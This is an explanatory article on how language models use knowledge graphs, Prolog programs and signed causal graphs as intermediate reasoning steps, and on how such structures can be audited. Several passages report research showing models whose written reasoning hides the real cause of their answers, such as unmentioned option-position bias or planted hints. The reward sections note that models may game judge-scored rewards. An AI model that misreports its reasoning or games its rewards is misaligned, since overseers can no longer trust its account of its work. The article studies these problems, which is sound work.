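# Knowledge Graphs and Symbolic Abstraction as Intermediate Steps in Language Models' Scientific Reasoning

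## Knowledge graphs, symbolic abstraction and what an audit asks

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. It can answer a scientific question immediately or write out some working first. The most common kind of working is a chain of thought, which is reasoning written in ordinary language. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model typically writes out Pythagoras' theorem, calculates that the third side is 13 cm, and adds the lengths to get 30 cm. Users can prompt a model to write such steps by including a few worked examples or just the instruction "Let's think step by step". Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1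 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, credit these steps with substantial gains on complex tasks.

Some systems use an intermediate step stricter than prose, such as a graph of concepts or a program, between the question and the answer. Their builders want better answers and a way for people to check how an answer was reached, but a system can achieve either aim without the other.

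### Triples, graphs and patterns

Suppose a chemist asks whether an additive will help a battery keep its capacity for longer. (The additive is invented, and the chemistry only has to be plausible.) One relevant fact can be written as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object: "additive, stabilises, electrode surface". A second triple might be "electrode surface, when stable slows, capacity loss". Together they make a small knowledge graph, with three concepts as its nodes and two labelled arrows as its edges. The arrows form a path of two hops from the additive to capacity loss. Reversing an arrow, or changing "stabilises" to "damages", changes the graph's meaning.

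Working graphs are much larger but consist of the same units. The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes MatKG, an openly released graph with more than 70,000 entities and 5.4 million triples, which links materials to their properties, applications and synthesis methods. *Generative and multimodal AI for materials prediction and design* (2026) reports that other materials graphs also include processes, measurement methods and scientific documents.

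Symbolic abstraction then replaces the particulars with symbols. The battery graph becomes "X stabilises Y; Y, when stable, slows Z; so X slows Z", which could also describe a primer that protects a steel surface from rust. *Graph-PRefLexOR and the Dawn of Interpretable AI Reasoning* (joshuaberkowitz.us) illustrates this with Newton's second law, F = ma, and Ohm's law, V = IR. Both reduce to y = kx, so whatever follows from the general form holds for forces and for currents.

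A reusable pattern leaves out details that may determine whether it is true in a given case. The additive might stabilise the surface but also use up lithium that the cell needs, so the conclusion "X slows Z" could be false even though both triples are correct.

### From task to answer

Buehler (2025), in *In-situ graph reasoning and knowledge expansion using Graph-PReFLexOR*, puts these pieces in a fixed order. A task T yields a knowledge graph G, the graph yields abstract patterns P, and the final answer A comes last:

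T → G → P → A

In the battery example, T is the chemist's question, G is the two triples, P is the pattern in X, Y and Z, and A is the sentence "yes, it should slow capacity loss". A model that answers directly goes T → A. A model that uses an ordinary chain of thought C goes T → C → A. C may contain the same facts, but it has no fixed parts that a program could pick out and compare.

The arrows are slightly misleading, though. A language model computes each new piece of text from everything that stands before it, so the probability of the whole output is

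p(G, P, A | T) = p(G | T) × p(P | T, G) × p(A | T, G, P)

and T is still present in the last factor. When the model comes to write its answer, it has the graph and the pattern in front of it, but also the original question and everything that training left in its parameters. The direct route from T to A therefore stays open. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, set the problem up in just this way, with a decision that the model predicts from the input and the intermediate structure together. Most of the difficulty in auditing such systems comes from that open route.

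### Where the structure comes from

In Buehler's scheme, the model itself writes the graph and then the answer in a single output. This needs no database and works for questions nobody has catalogued. But the edges are only as reliable as the model, and an error about electrode surfaces can appear in both the graph and the answer, so each seems to confirm the other.

Other systems fetch the structure from outside the model. The survey *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) compares a model that answers directly, from knowledge fixed at training time, with two kinds of retrieval. In plain retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In graph retrieval, the program finds nodes and edges instead. For the battery question, it might start at the additive and collect everything within two hops. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*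 describes a working example, KGQA4MAT, which uses a language model to translate a question into a formal query over a curated graph of metal-organic frameworks (a class of porous crystals). In the basic arrangement, the model still writes the answer and may ignore the retrieved edges.

The structure can also be code that another program runs. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, work with Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. The battery argument comes out in three lines:

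```
stabilises(additive, surface).
slows_loss(X) :- stabilises(X, surface).
?- slows_loss(additive).
```

The first line is a fact, the second is a rule (X slows loss if X stabilises the surface), and the third is a query, for which the Prolog engine returns "true". Without the first line, a standard engine no longer returns "true". The engine carries out the last step using only the program, with no background knowledge of batteries. But it cannot check whether the fact or the rule is correct, and a model can write a program that contains only a finished result. One of Mellgren and colleagues' training schemes penalises hard-coded solutions for that reason.

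Real systems mix edges taken from papers with edges proposed by the model. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* also describes a design in which the model proposes new concepts and relations at each step, merges them into a growing graph and builds its next prompt from the result. An auditor of such a graph needs a record of where each edge came from, since edges from papers and edges from the model look the same in the merged graph.

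### Training a model to produce it

Builders can ask for a structure in the prompt, or they can train for it. A method that recurs in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a score decides which tries to encourage. The model writes several answers to one question, a reward function scores each, and the training compares every score with the group's average. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula as

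advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model writes four answers to the battery question and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct answer more likely and the text of the others less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out.

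Whether training favors accurate graphs depends on what the reward measures. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues scored the correctness of the final answer and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Such a reward reinforces a graph with a false edge as much as a sound one, as long as a correct answer follows. *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination* (Pal, Sourav and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train models that build a graph as one phase of their reasoning.

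### Why prose seemed too little

Much of the case for stricter structure goes back to 2023 experiments in which models' written reasoning turned out not to have produced their answers. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the position, but their written explanations never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the bias favoured wrong answers. Also in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short at various points and asked for the answer anyway. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Mellgren and colleagues cite this kind of evidence as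 their reason for turning to Prolog.

Later work has complicated the finding but not overturned it. Newer models still leave things out. Barez and colleagues report a 2025 test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that when a model doesn't mention a hint, its explanation may only be incomplete. When they drew 16 samples per question from a 4-billion-parameter model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90%, but extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or visual marks.

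How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning also varies with the difficulty of the problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted numerical errors in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model. It carried the error through to a wrong answer in about 4% of cases on grade-school problems and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step well before the written reasoning ends. So some chains of thought determine the answer, but a reader cannot tell which ones just by reading them.

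### Five properties of an auditable answer

Replacing prose with a graph does not by itself remove this problem. Mellgren and colleagues call their best-structured programs "auditable", Pal and colleagues call hypotheses "traceable", and Buehler calls discovery "transparent". Each of these words could refer to any of five properties.

An answer agrees with the intermediate structure if the structure implies it. For example, the two battery triples imply that the additive slows capacity loss. If the model concludes that the additive has no effect, its answer disagrees with the graph, even if every edge is true, well sourced and easy to read. Somov and colleagues make the check exact by choosing tasks where a fixed rule, C, computes the answer from the structure, for instance by adding up the marks on a grading checklist. A program can then test whether the answer A equals C(G), where G is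 the structure.

Sufficiency is stricter than agreement because it requires that the answer can be reconstructed from the structure alone. If the second triple is deleted, only "additive, stabilises, electrode surface" remains. A battery chemist would still draw the expected conclusion, so agreement holds in the ordinary sense of "implies". Someone who knows no chemistry could conclude only that the additive stabilises the electrode surface. Zaman and Srivastava describe sufficient detail as whatever an outside observer needs to reproduce the model's prediction. For a fair test, that observer should have no knowledge of the field, since an expert will fill the gap without noticing. An answer that contradicts its graph cannot be reconstructed from it, so sufficiency never holds without agreement. In code the two are nearly the same, because an interpreter has no background knowledge with which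 to fill gaps.

A graph can be true and sufficient, with a citation on every edge, even if the model did not use it to reach its answer. Dependence, which many papers call faithfulness, means that changing the structure changes the answer accordingly. Experimenters test for it by intervention, editing the structure while holding everything else fixed. For example, an experimenter replaces "stabilises" with "damages" in the graph, leaves the chemist's question alone and has the model answer again. If the model still writes that the additive slows capacity loss, it answered directly from the question without using the graph. Somov and colleagues found this pattern across twelve models, whose answers tended to match the models' own structures but fail to follow edits to them.

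A model that follows every edit to its knowledge graph will follow an auditor's corrections, but it will also follow wrong edits and errors already in the graph. Even when an answer responds to the graph, it can also depend partly on a hint in the prompt that no edge records. Barez and colleagues therefore treat completeness, the disclosure of every critical cause, as a separate requirement for a faithful explanation.

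An answer can agree with the graph, be rebuilt from it and change when someone edits it, and still be wrong. Suppose the additive actually attacks the electrode surface, and the model wrote "stabilises" without any evidence. The structure also needs grounding, which means that each element must be tied to evidence outside the model, such as a paper, a database entry or a measurement. For example, one graph from the materials platform in *ALKEMIE Agent* (2026) keeps publication data as source evidence, which a doubtful reader can consult. The graph has 230,417 edges and draws on a corpus of 10,346 publications on two-dimensional magnetic materials.

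A grounded edge can still be false, because it may rest on a bad paper or a misreading of a good one, and an ungrounded edge may happen to be right. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) warns that errors made in extracting facts from text limit a graph's correctness and can carry over into later reasoning. A citation gives the auditor a way to check an edge, but someone still has to check it.

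Whoever checks the graph needs it to be legible, meaning that they can read its structure and find its errors in reasonable time. If the two battery triples were among 400 others, with "electrode surface" under five different names and one arrow reversed, a chemist could spend an afternoon on the graph and miss the error. A program could still trace the path instantly, and the answer might agree with the graph, depend on it and, apart from that one edge, rest on cited papers. Only a timed trial with human readers can establish legibility.

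Readers can also mistake legibility for dependence, because a structure that reads well looks as if the model relied on it to reach its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps of written reasoning mattered by restarting a model many times from each point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two self-checking sentences looked equally important, but one made no difference to the chance of reaching that answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

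## Models trained to write their own graph

Graph-PRefLexOR is a series of small language models that work in order from task to graph to pattern to answer. Markus Buehler, a materials scientist at MIT, introduced the series in January 2025. It builds on his earlier system, *PRefLexOR* (Buehler, 2024), which required no graph. In that system, a model goes through phases of thinking and reflection and improves its response by repeated sampling. Buehler's examples came from biological materials. The code his laboratory released (lamm-mit, *PRefLexOR*) marks the reflective phases in the text so that a program can separate the thinking from the answer, but the thinking is still prose.

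The 2025 model has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. Buehler argued that picking likely words isn't enough for scientific reasoning, because a solution also has to conform to structures or rules. He took inspiration for the graph from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by how they relate to each other, not by what they are made of.

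### The knowledge garden

Some of Buehler's demonstrations used a procedure he calls "knowledge garden growth". The model writes a graph while answering a prompt. Then a person or the model writes a new prompt, the model produces another graph, and the new concepts and relations join the old ones. Many rounds of this produce one large graph.

One garden started from the prompt "Discuss protein design based on collagen and elastin". Buehler also told the system to invent questions that would bring in distant fields such as philosophy or art. He then ranked the nodes with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a node a high score when other high-scoring nodes point to it. The top node was "bioluminescent biomaterial", and "protein", "installation", "elastin" and "concept" were also near the top. Collagen, which the prompt had named, was not among these five. The graph also contained "thin places",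 sites where the boundary between the physical world and a transcendent one seems thin, an idea Buehler traces to Celtic mythology. He presents its link to bioluminescence as an example of the model relating distant subjects.

PageRank measures a node's position among the other nodes, so the ranking shows which concepts the model kept returning to. It can't show that a bioluminescent protein material would work, and it is hard to think of a measurement that would confirm an edge from thin places to biomaterials. That may not matter to a researcher who only wants unusual ideas and will discard most of them, but it matters more if the garden is meant to store knowledge, because later prompts build on earlier graphs and a bad edge can lead to others. Buehler (2025) later automated the whole loop with a reasoning model.

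### Six blocks of output

The series then grew to several sizes. The hosting company Featherless lists *Graph-Preflexor-1.7b_08012026* and *Graph-Preflexor-3b_08012026*, both published on 8 January 2026. The model card (a public documentation page) for lamm-mit's *Graph-Preflexor-8b_12292025*, which has 8 billion parameters, gives the clearest account of how the newer models work. It includes a complete sample output for a prompt requesting a short introduction to materiomics, described in the output as a combination of materials science with "omics" methods such as genomics.

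The output starts with a brainstorm, a loose paragraph of mechanisms, variables and hypotheses. The brainstorm in the sample mentions self-assembly, phase transitions and protein folding, and links the field to the wider context of "nanotechnology, sustainable materials, and AI-driven R&D".

The model next writes the graph in words, listing twelve entities and connecting them with arrows, for instance from high-throughput analysis to predictive modelling to material properties. It then writes the graph again in JSON, a standard data format, giving every edge a source, a relation and a target, such as "PredictiveModeling, predicts, MaterialProperties". The sample's JSON has 12 nodes and 12 edges, and a program can load it, draw it and search it for paths. The JSON leaves out some detail. The graph in words lists genomics, proteomics and metabolomics in brackets after "omics", while the JSON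 has a single node for all of them.

In the patterns block, the model is supposed to compress the graph into reusable principles. The sample has two patterns. One is a "predictive pipeline" from materials science and omics to material properties. The other, called an "inspiration loop", goes from biological inspiration to data-driven design to materiomics. It isn't a loop, because no edge leads back to biological inspiration. The battery pattern replaced names with the symbols X, Y and Z, but neither of these patterns does that. They are closer to summaries of paths in the graph.

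In a synthesis block, the model turns the graph back into connected prose. It then closes its internal reasoning and writes the answer for the user. lamm-mit says this answer is derived from the graph and the synthesis and should remain consistent with the JSON.

The order of the blocks doesn't enforce that. The model can answer directly from the question, or it can carry a claim from the brainstorm into the answer without putting it in the graph.

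### Two stages of training

The 8-billion-parameter model started as Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. lamm-mit first trained it with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a method that learns from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. ORPO makes the preferred output more likely, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and adds a penalty that depends on how the two outputs compare:

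loss = −log p(preferred) + λ × [−log σ(log(odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)))]

Here p is a probability adjusted for the length of the text, the odds are p / (1 − p), σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the preferred output has a p of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, the ratio is 2.25, and the penalty before weighting is 0.37. If training lowers the rejected output's p to 0.2, the ratio rises to 6 and the penalty falls to 0.15. This stage was meant to teach the layout, with its labelled blocks and a graph that a program can parse.

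The next stage was GRPO. The prompts came with reference answers. The model wrote eight outputs for each prompt, and lamm-mit scored them with help from a judge model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

Anyone who wants to repeat the training should read the model card carefully. It wrongly expands ORPO as "Offline Reinforcement Preference Optimization" and GRPO as "Generative Reinforcement Preference Optimization". It also names different datasets in the GRPO command and in the description of that stage.

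### What the reward pays for

The reward for each output is a weighted sum of six terms:

R = 0.30 × correctness + 0.25 × graph utility + 0.15 × format + 0.10 × validity + 0.10 × diversity + 0.10 × structure

The table sets each term against the five properties of an auditable answer: agreement, sufficiency, dependence, grounding and legibility.

| Term | Weight | What raises the score | Property it rewards |
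|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | The final answer matches the reference answer | None; it concerns the answer alone |
| Graph utility | 0.25 | The graph alone contains enough to reconstruct the answer | Sufficiency |
| Format | 0.15 | The required blocks are present and the JSON parses | A precondition for legibility |
| Validity | 0.10 | Nodes, edges and connections are structurally sound | A precondition for legibility |
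| Diversity | 0.10 | Nodes and relations cover varied concepts | None |
| Structure | 0.10 | The graph has depth, internal nodes and non-trivial connections | None |

Graph utility is the unusual term because few training schemes reward sufficiency. A fair test needs an observer without knowledge of materials science, but Grok has a good deal of it and could give credit for an edge that is missing from the graph. lamm-mit also doesn't specify whether "the answer" is the model's own or the reference. If it is the model's own, a false graph that leads to a false answer can get full marks for utility. If it is the reference, a model can get full marks for its graph and then write an answer that contradicts it, so the term wouldn't ensure even that the graph and answer agree.

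The reward has no term for dependence, which would require intervening on the graph, or for grounding, which would require comparing edges with outside evidence. The correctness term may help indirectly, because if accurate graphs tend to produce correct answers, GRPO will reinforce both. However, it will also reinforce a false edge in an otherwise good output.

The weights can also favour a less correct answer if its graph is richer. Format, validity, diversity and structure make up 45% of the reward, and a graph can score well on all four while being wrong. If each term runs from 0 to 1, an output that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 each for diversity and structure gets 0.35 from these three terms. An output that scores 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for each of the other two gets 0.36. If the outputs are otherwise equal, GRPO would favour the second. A richer graph may also be harder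 to read, so rewarding diversity and structure can reduce legibility.

lamm-mit's *Graph-PRefLexOR-4B-Inpainting*, a related model with 4 billion parameters, repairs and completes graphs of scientific mechanisms. Instead of a judge, a program computes its reward by comparing its output with a reference graph. On 512 validation tasks, the share of valid outputs rose from 64% for the base model to 99% after training. The score for correct edges rose from 0.35 to 0.41, and the share of outputs that reproduced the whole reference graph rose from 6% to 17%. The scoring counts an edge with a reasonable synonym as wrong. Even so, training improved the form of the graphs far more than their content, and lamm-mit warns that a graph in the right format may still be scientifically incorrect.

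### The sample answer against its graph

The materiomics sample helps show how much a reward for sufficiency achieves. The final answer is a six-sentence paragraph containing about fourteen claims. The table compares each claim with the twelve edges in the JSON and then with the rest of the output.

| Claim in the answer | Edges behind it | Elsewhere in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Materiomics merges materials science with omics | Yes: two "integrates" edges | Brainstorm, synthesis |
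| Omics includes genomics, proteomics and metabolomics | None | Brainstorm, graph in words |
| Data go into models that predict material properties | Yes: high-throughput "feeds" modelling, which "predicts" properties | Brainstorm, patterns |
| The field works at atomic and molecular scales | None | Brainstorm |
| It uses high-throughput techniques and computational models | In part: a path reaches both, but one "validates" the other | Synthesis |
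| It generates vast datasets on composition, structure, processing and properties | None | Brainstorm, in part |
| Prediction makes rational design possible | None: both are nodes, but no path leads from prediction to design | Brainstorm |
| Self-assembly, phase transitions and defect engineering underpin the field | In part: all three "influence" material properties | Brainstorm |
| Defect engineering improves strength or conductivity | In part: "influences" properties, with none named | None |
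| Biological inspiration leads to a data-driven approach | Yes: "guides" and "applies" | Patterns, synthesis |
| The field speeds up discovery | None | Synthesis |
| It advances nanotechnology, sustainable materials and AI-driven R&D | None | Brainstorm, in the same words |
| It replaces trial and error | None | Synthesis |
| It will transform industries from electronics to energy storage | None | None |

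The graph's edges support three claims, partly support another three and don't support the remaining eight. Dividing the sentences differently might give other totals, and a single sample that lamm-mit chose as an illustration can't establish a rate. But the answer clearly contains much more than the graph. Someone who knew nothing about materials could use the twelve edges to write that materiomics integrates materials science and omics, but couldn't explain self-assembly, as the answer does, because the graph contains only its name and one edge.

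Nothing in the answer directly contradicts the graph, so it would probably pass a check for agreement. The unsupported claims are additions, and most have a visible source in the prose blocks. The clearest example is the phrase about nanotechnology, sustainable materials and AI-driven R&D, which appears in the brainstorm and the answer but in neither version of the graph. The model may have copied the phrase from the brainstorm or produced the same stock phrase twice, and we can't tell which from the text alone. The remark about electronics and energy storage has no source earlier in the output. It presumably comes from the model's training, and readers can't use the graph to check it.

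An edge can be questionable too. A biologist might say that "omics, enables, high-throughput" is backwards, since fast sequencing machines made modern genomics possible. The model wrote the edge without evidence, and no reward term would have flagged it for checking.

### The evaluation of 2026

Pal and colleagues tested the series more broadly, comparing the GRPO-trained models with their base models on 100 open-ended questions from the materials science and mechanics literature. The trained models scored 40 to 65% higher, with the largest gains in the traceability of the reasoning. If these are relative gains, a rise from 5 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale would count as 50%.

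In their abstract, Pal and colleagues don't say who or what graded traceability, or how, and the meaning of the result depends on both. If the grader only looked for visible steps leading to the answer, a model trained to print labelled blocks would have an advantage over an ordinary model, whatever the blocks contained. If the grader was a language model similar to the judge used in training, some of the gain could come from learning to produce what such judges score highly. If the grader deleted a step and checked whether the answer changed, the test would come much closer to measuring whether the answer depended on that step.

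The comparison with base models also favours the trained models. Unlike its base model, a trained model has practised on scientific questions, received rewards for good answers and learned to write a graph, so the gain could come from any of the three. In *Mat-Pref*, Leung, Kim and Park took Qwen3-8B, the same base model that lamm-mit used, and applied supervised fine-tuning and GRPO to questions about swapping one ion for another in inorganic crystals. The training steps they describe don't include a graph. The model reached 71.6% on families of crystal structures that it had not seen in training, more than 20 percentage points above a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without this training, and the whole pipeline cost under $50. This shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can improve a great deal in materials science without learning to write a graph, but the questions have definite answers,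 so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to open-ended hypotheses.

A better control would train the same base model on the same questions with GRPO but without the graph. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes close to this in other subjects, using models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Its graphs represent computations that a program can execute, so they are stricter than Graph-PRefLexOR's maps of concepts. GRPO with graphs did better than ordinary GRPO on four of five datasets, including ProofWriter, a test of multi-step logical deduction, and the outputs were substantially shorter. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GRPO with graphs scored 0.19, compared with 0.61 for ordinary GRPO and 0.26 for models fine-tuned to give only an answer. The graphs were mostly valid, but the models combined the computations incorrectly. So whether a graph helps seems to depend heavily on the task,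 and the 40 to 65% can't be credited to the graph without a similar control in materials science.

The strongest general models do advanced scientific work without being required to write a graph. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which could search the literature and write its own scripts, answered 98% correctly at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 54%. The grading covered only the final answers, so the scores don't measure how easily a person could check the work. Unlike Pal and colleagues' questions, each problem also has one correct result. Still, good scientific reasoning evidently doesn't require a graph, so the case for Graph-PRefLexOR depends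 mainly on whether its graphs help people check and reuse the reasoning.

### Wider exploration and longer connections

Pal and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how widely the models explored. An embedding represents a passage as a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Semantic diversity, measured by the spread of these lists, was two to three times greater for Graph-PRefLexOR than for the baselines.

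Greater diversity is useful for generating hypotheses, since a model that keeps proposing the same mechanism is not much help. But false ideas increase diversity as much as true ones. The published 8-billion-parameter model was also rewarded for including diverse concepts in its graph. If the evaluated models had the same reward, their greater diversity shows that the training had its intended effect.

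In another experiment, they let the models keep expanding their graphs while answering. The extra computation mostly connected distant concepts within a bounded range of meaning, and did less to widen that range. In the battery example, a model might link the additive to a primer for steel through their shared effect on a surface, without bringing in any new chemistry. Such a link can be a good hypothesis, since useful ideas often come from joining two known things. But these edges are also the hardest to ground, because no paper will contain a really new connection yet. And a model that only recombines what it already contains needs outside evidence to correct a false belief, however long it thinks.

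### Hidden states and dependence

Pal and colleagues came closest to testing dependence when they measured how well the reasoning and the answer match. They used two methods. The first, semantic backtracking, goes from the answer back to the reasoning in search of related content, as its name suggests. The second uses the model's hidden states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Comparing these lists layer by layer shows whether the model represents its reasoning and its answer in similar ways. With both methods, they found a stronger alignment between structured reasoning and final answers.

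This is what one would expect if the answer came from the graph. One would expect it in other cases too, because the graph and the answer both respond to the same question. A common measure of alignment is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common:

similarity = (r · a) / (|r| |a|)

Let r be the hidden state for the reasoning and a the hidden state for the answer. Suppose they share a part t that comes from the topic and each has a part of its own, so that r = t + g and a = t + h. Let t have length 2 and let g and h have length 1, with all three at right angles. Then r · a = 4, r and a each have length √5, and their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. The similarity is high even though g and h, the parts specific to the graph and to the answer, are unrelated. A model trained to restate the topic in block after block could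 raise the similarity by making t larger.

A useful control would compare each answer with a graph from another of the model's attempts at the same question. If the alignment were just as strong, the shared question would be enough to explain it. If the answer matched its own graph much better, something specific to that attempt would connect the two, though it might still be the brainstorm that came before both. The existing finding does rule out a model whose graph and answer are largely unrelated, which would have counted against the answer depending on the graph.

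Testing whether the answer depends on the graph requires an intervention. In the materiomics sample, an experimenter could delete the edge from defect engineering to material properties, have the model write the rest again, and check whether the answer still includes the claim that defect engineering improves materials. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with defect engineering also removed from the brainstorm and the graph in words, because the model could otherwise take the claim from there.

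## Symbolic abstraction: from a pattern in words to a rule that computes

The "predictive pipeline" in Graph-PRefLexOR's materiomics sample becomes "A plus B leads to C" when letters replace the names. Nobody can calculate with this line until they decide what "plus" and "leads to" mean, even though it looks like an equation.

A reader can reconcile the line with almost any case by choosing its meaning after seeing the case. A case with A and B but no C refutes the line if "leads to" means "always produces", but not if it means "tends to produce". Similarly, finding C with A alone is a problem if "plus" means that C needs both, but not if A and B contribute separately.

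A single case in which A and B are true but C is false disproves the rule "C is true whenever A and B are both true". Likewise, the values A = 2, B = 3 and C = 6 disprove the rule C = A + B. Given A and B, a program can use either rule to work out C without knowing what the letters stand for. People call both patterns in words and rules like these "symbolic abstraction", but only the rules yield an answer by calculation. The patterns in Buehler's scheme may still be useful, for instance by suggesting an analogy, but someone has to interpret them.

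*Structural Chain-of-Thought* tests this difference by redefining addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in each of a set of grade-school word problems. To take an invented example, if a + b means 2a + 3b, then 4 + 5 is 23. The prompt states the new definitions. Small models fine-tuned to give only an answer scored 0%. Models fine-tuned on ordinary chains of thought averaged 24%, and models trained by reinforcement learning to write a graph of operations, which a program then executes, averaged 35%. The program did the arithmetic for the graph-writing models, which probably explains some of their lead. *From Abstraction to Action* (2026) similarly reports that making abstractions explicit and executable was a major factor in how well models followed instructions.

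### Arrows with plus and minus signs

In many scientific claims, more of a cause produces either more or less of an effect. A signed causal graph records this direction by marking each arrow with a plus for more or a minus for less. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows.

*Assessing statistical significance in causal graphs* describes how biologists use such graphs for genes, compounds and cell processes. If a drug suppresses a protein and the protein suppresses a gene, the two negative signs multiply to a positive, so the drug should raise the gene's activity. Unlike "A plus B leads to C", this prediction is testable, because an experiment in which the gene's activity falls would contradict the graph.

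The rule works only if each edge's sign is justified. *Causal Diagrams* (Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto, 2020), a guide for epidemiologists, allows a plus sign only where raising the cause increases the effect or leaves it unchanged, whatever the values of the effect's other causes. If an additive protects a battery at low doses but clogs it at high doses, the edge between them has no sign, and neither does any path through that edge.

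Paths can also disagree. *An algorithm for score aggregation over causal biological networks* calls a network causally inconsistent if the sign between two nodes depends on the path chosen. Signs alone can't settle such a case. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, give an example from CLADDER, a test of causal reasoning. If a husband sets an alarm clock, it is more likely to ring, but his wife is less likely to set it herself. She sets it 74% of the time if he doesn't and 24% of the time if he does. The alarm rings 8% of the time if neither sets it, 54% if only she does, 41% if only he does and 86% if both do. So the chance of ringing is

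- if he sets it: 0.24 × 0.86 + 0.76 × 0.41 = 0.52
- if he doesn't: 0.74 × 0.54 + 0.26 × 0.08 = 0.42

The positive path is stronger, but nobody could know that without the numbers.

### How Causal-Audit builds and weighs a graph

*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies signed graphs to questions that come without numbers or a supporting text. Each question asks whether an intervention makes an outcome more or less likely. The system needs no training. In four stages, it sends a series of prompts to an existing language model and combines the replies with fixed formulas.

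The model extracts the intervention and the target from the question. If the question is whether an additive makes "less battery life" more or less likely, the target becomes "battery life", and the system stores "less" separately. If the graph shows that the additive lengthens battery life, the answer is then "less likely".

The graph grows outward from the intervention, one layer at a time. For each concept in the current layer, the model proposes up to three effects and labels each "increases" or "decreases". The prompt lists the concepts already visited so that the search doesn't repeat them. The model also compares each new concept with the target, and the system keeps the two most promising ones for the next layer, up to a depth of four. Lan and colleagues argue that without this comparison, the graph would fill up with loosely related concepts. If the search comes close to the target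 without reaching it, the model judges whether a direct link is plausible, and if so, the system adds one, called a bridge edge.

**Auditing.** The system lists paths of up to six edges from the intervention to the target and discards any that contradict the intervention. For each remaining edge, the model judges whether removing or reversing the cause would change the effect, which gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The premise check below is 1 for a path that passes and 0 for one that contradicts the intervention:

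audit score = premise check × product of the edge confidences

The system drops paths that score below 0.6.

**Aggregation.** Each surviving path gets a sign and a weight:

path sign = product of the edge signs

path weight = audit score × exp(−γ × number of bridge edges)

Here γ sets the penalty for bridge edges. The system adds the weights of the positive paths to get W⁺ and those of the negative paths to get W⁻. The larger total decides the direction. With n paths, and a tiny number ε to prevent division by zero,

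graph confidence = |W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻ + ε) × log(1 + n)

The model then receives the paths and produces its own verdict. The final answer is the graph's direction if the graph confidence is above a threshold τ, and the model's verdict otherwise.

### A worked example

Suppose the system finds two paths from the additive to battery life. All the numbers here are invented, including a γ of 0.5.

| Path | Edge signs | Edge confidences | Bridge edges | Weight |
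|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive → surface stability → battery life | +, + | 0.9, 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Additive → usable capacity → battery life | −, + | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 | 0.42 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.255 |

The negative path captures the possibility that the additive uses up lithium. With the natural logarithm, the graph confidence is

(0.72 − 0.255) / (0.72 + 0.255) × ln 3 ≈ 0.477 × 1.099 ≈ 0.52

and the graph's direction is "longer battery life".

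That calculation leaves out the audit threshold. The negative path has an audit score of 0.42, below Lan and colleagues' threshold of 0.6, so the system would drop it before adding anything up. With only the positive path left, the confidence would rise to ln 2, or about 0.69, because the evidence against the answer had been discarded. Lan and colleagues want only validated evidence to count, and a chain of doubtful steps does deserve less trust than a single solid one. Still, a battery chemist might need to know about the lithium problem.

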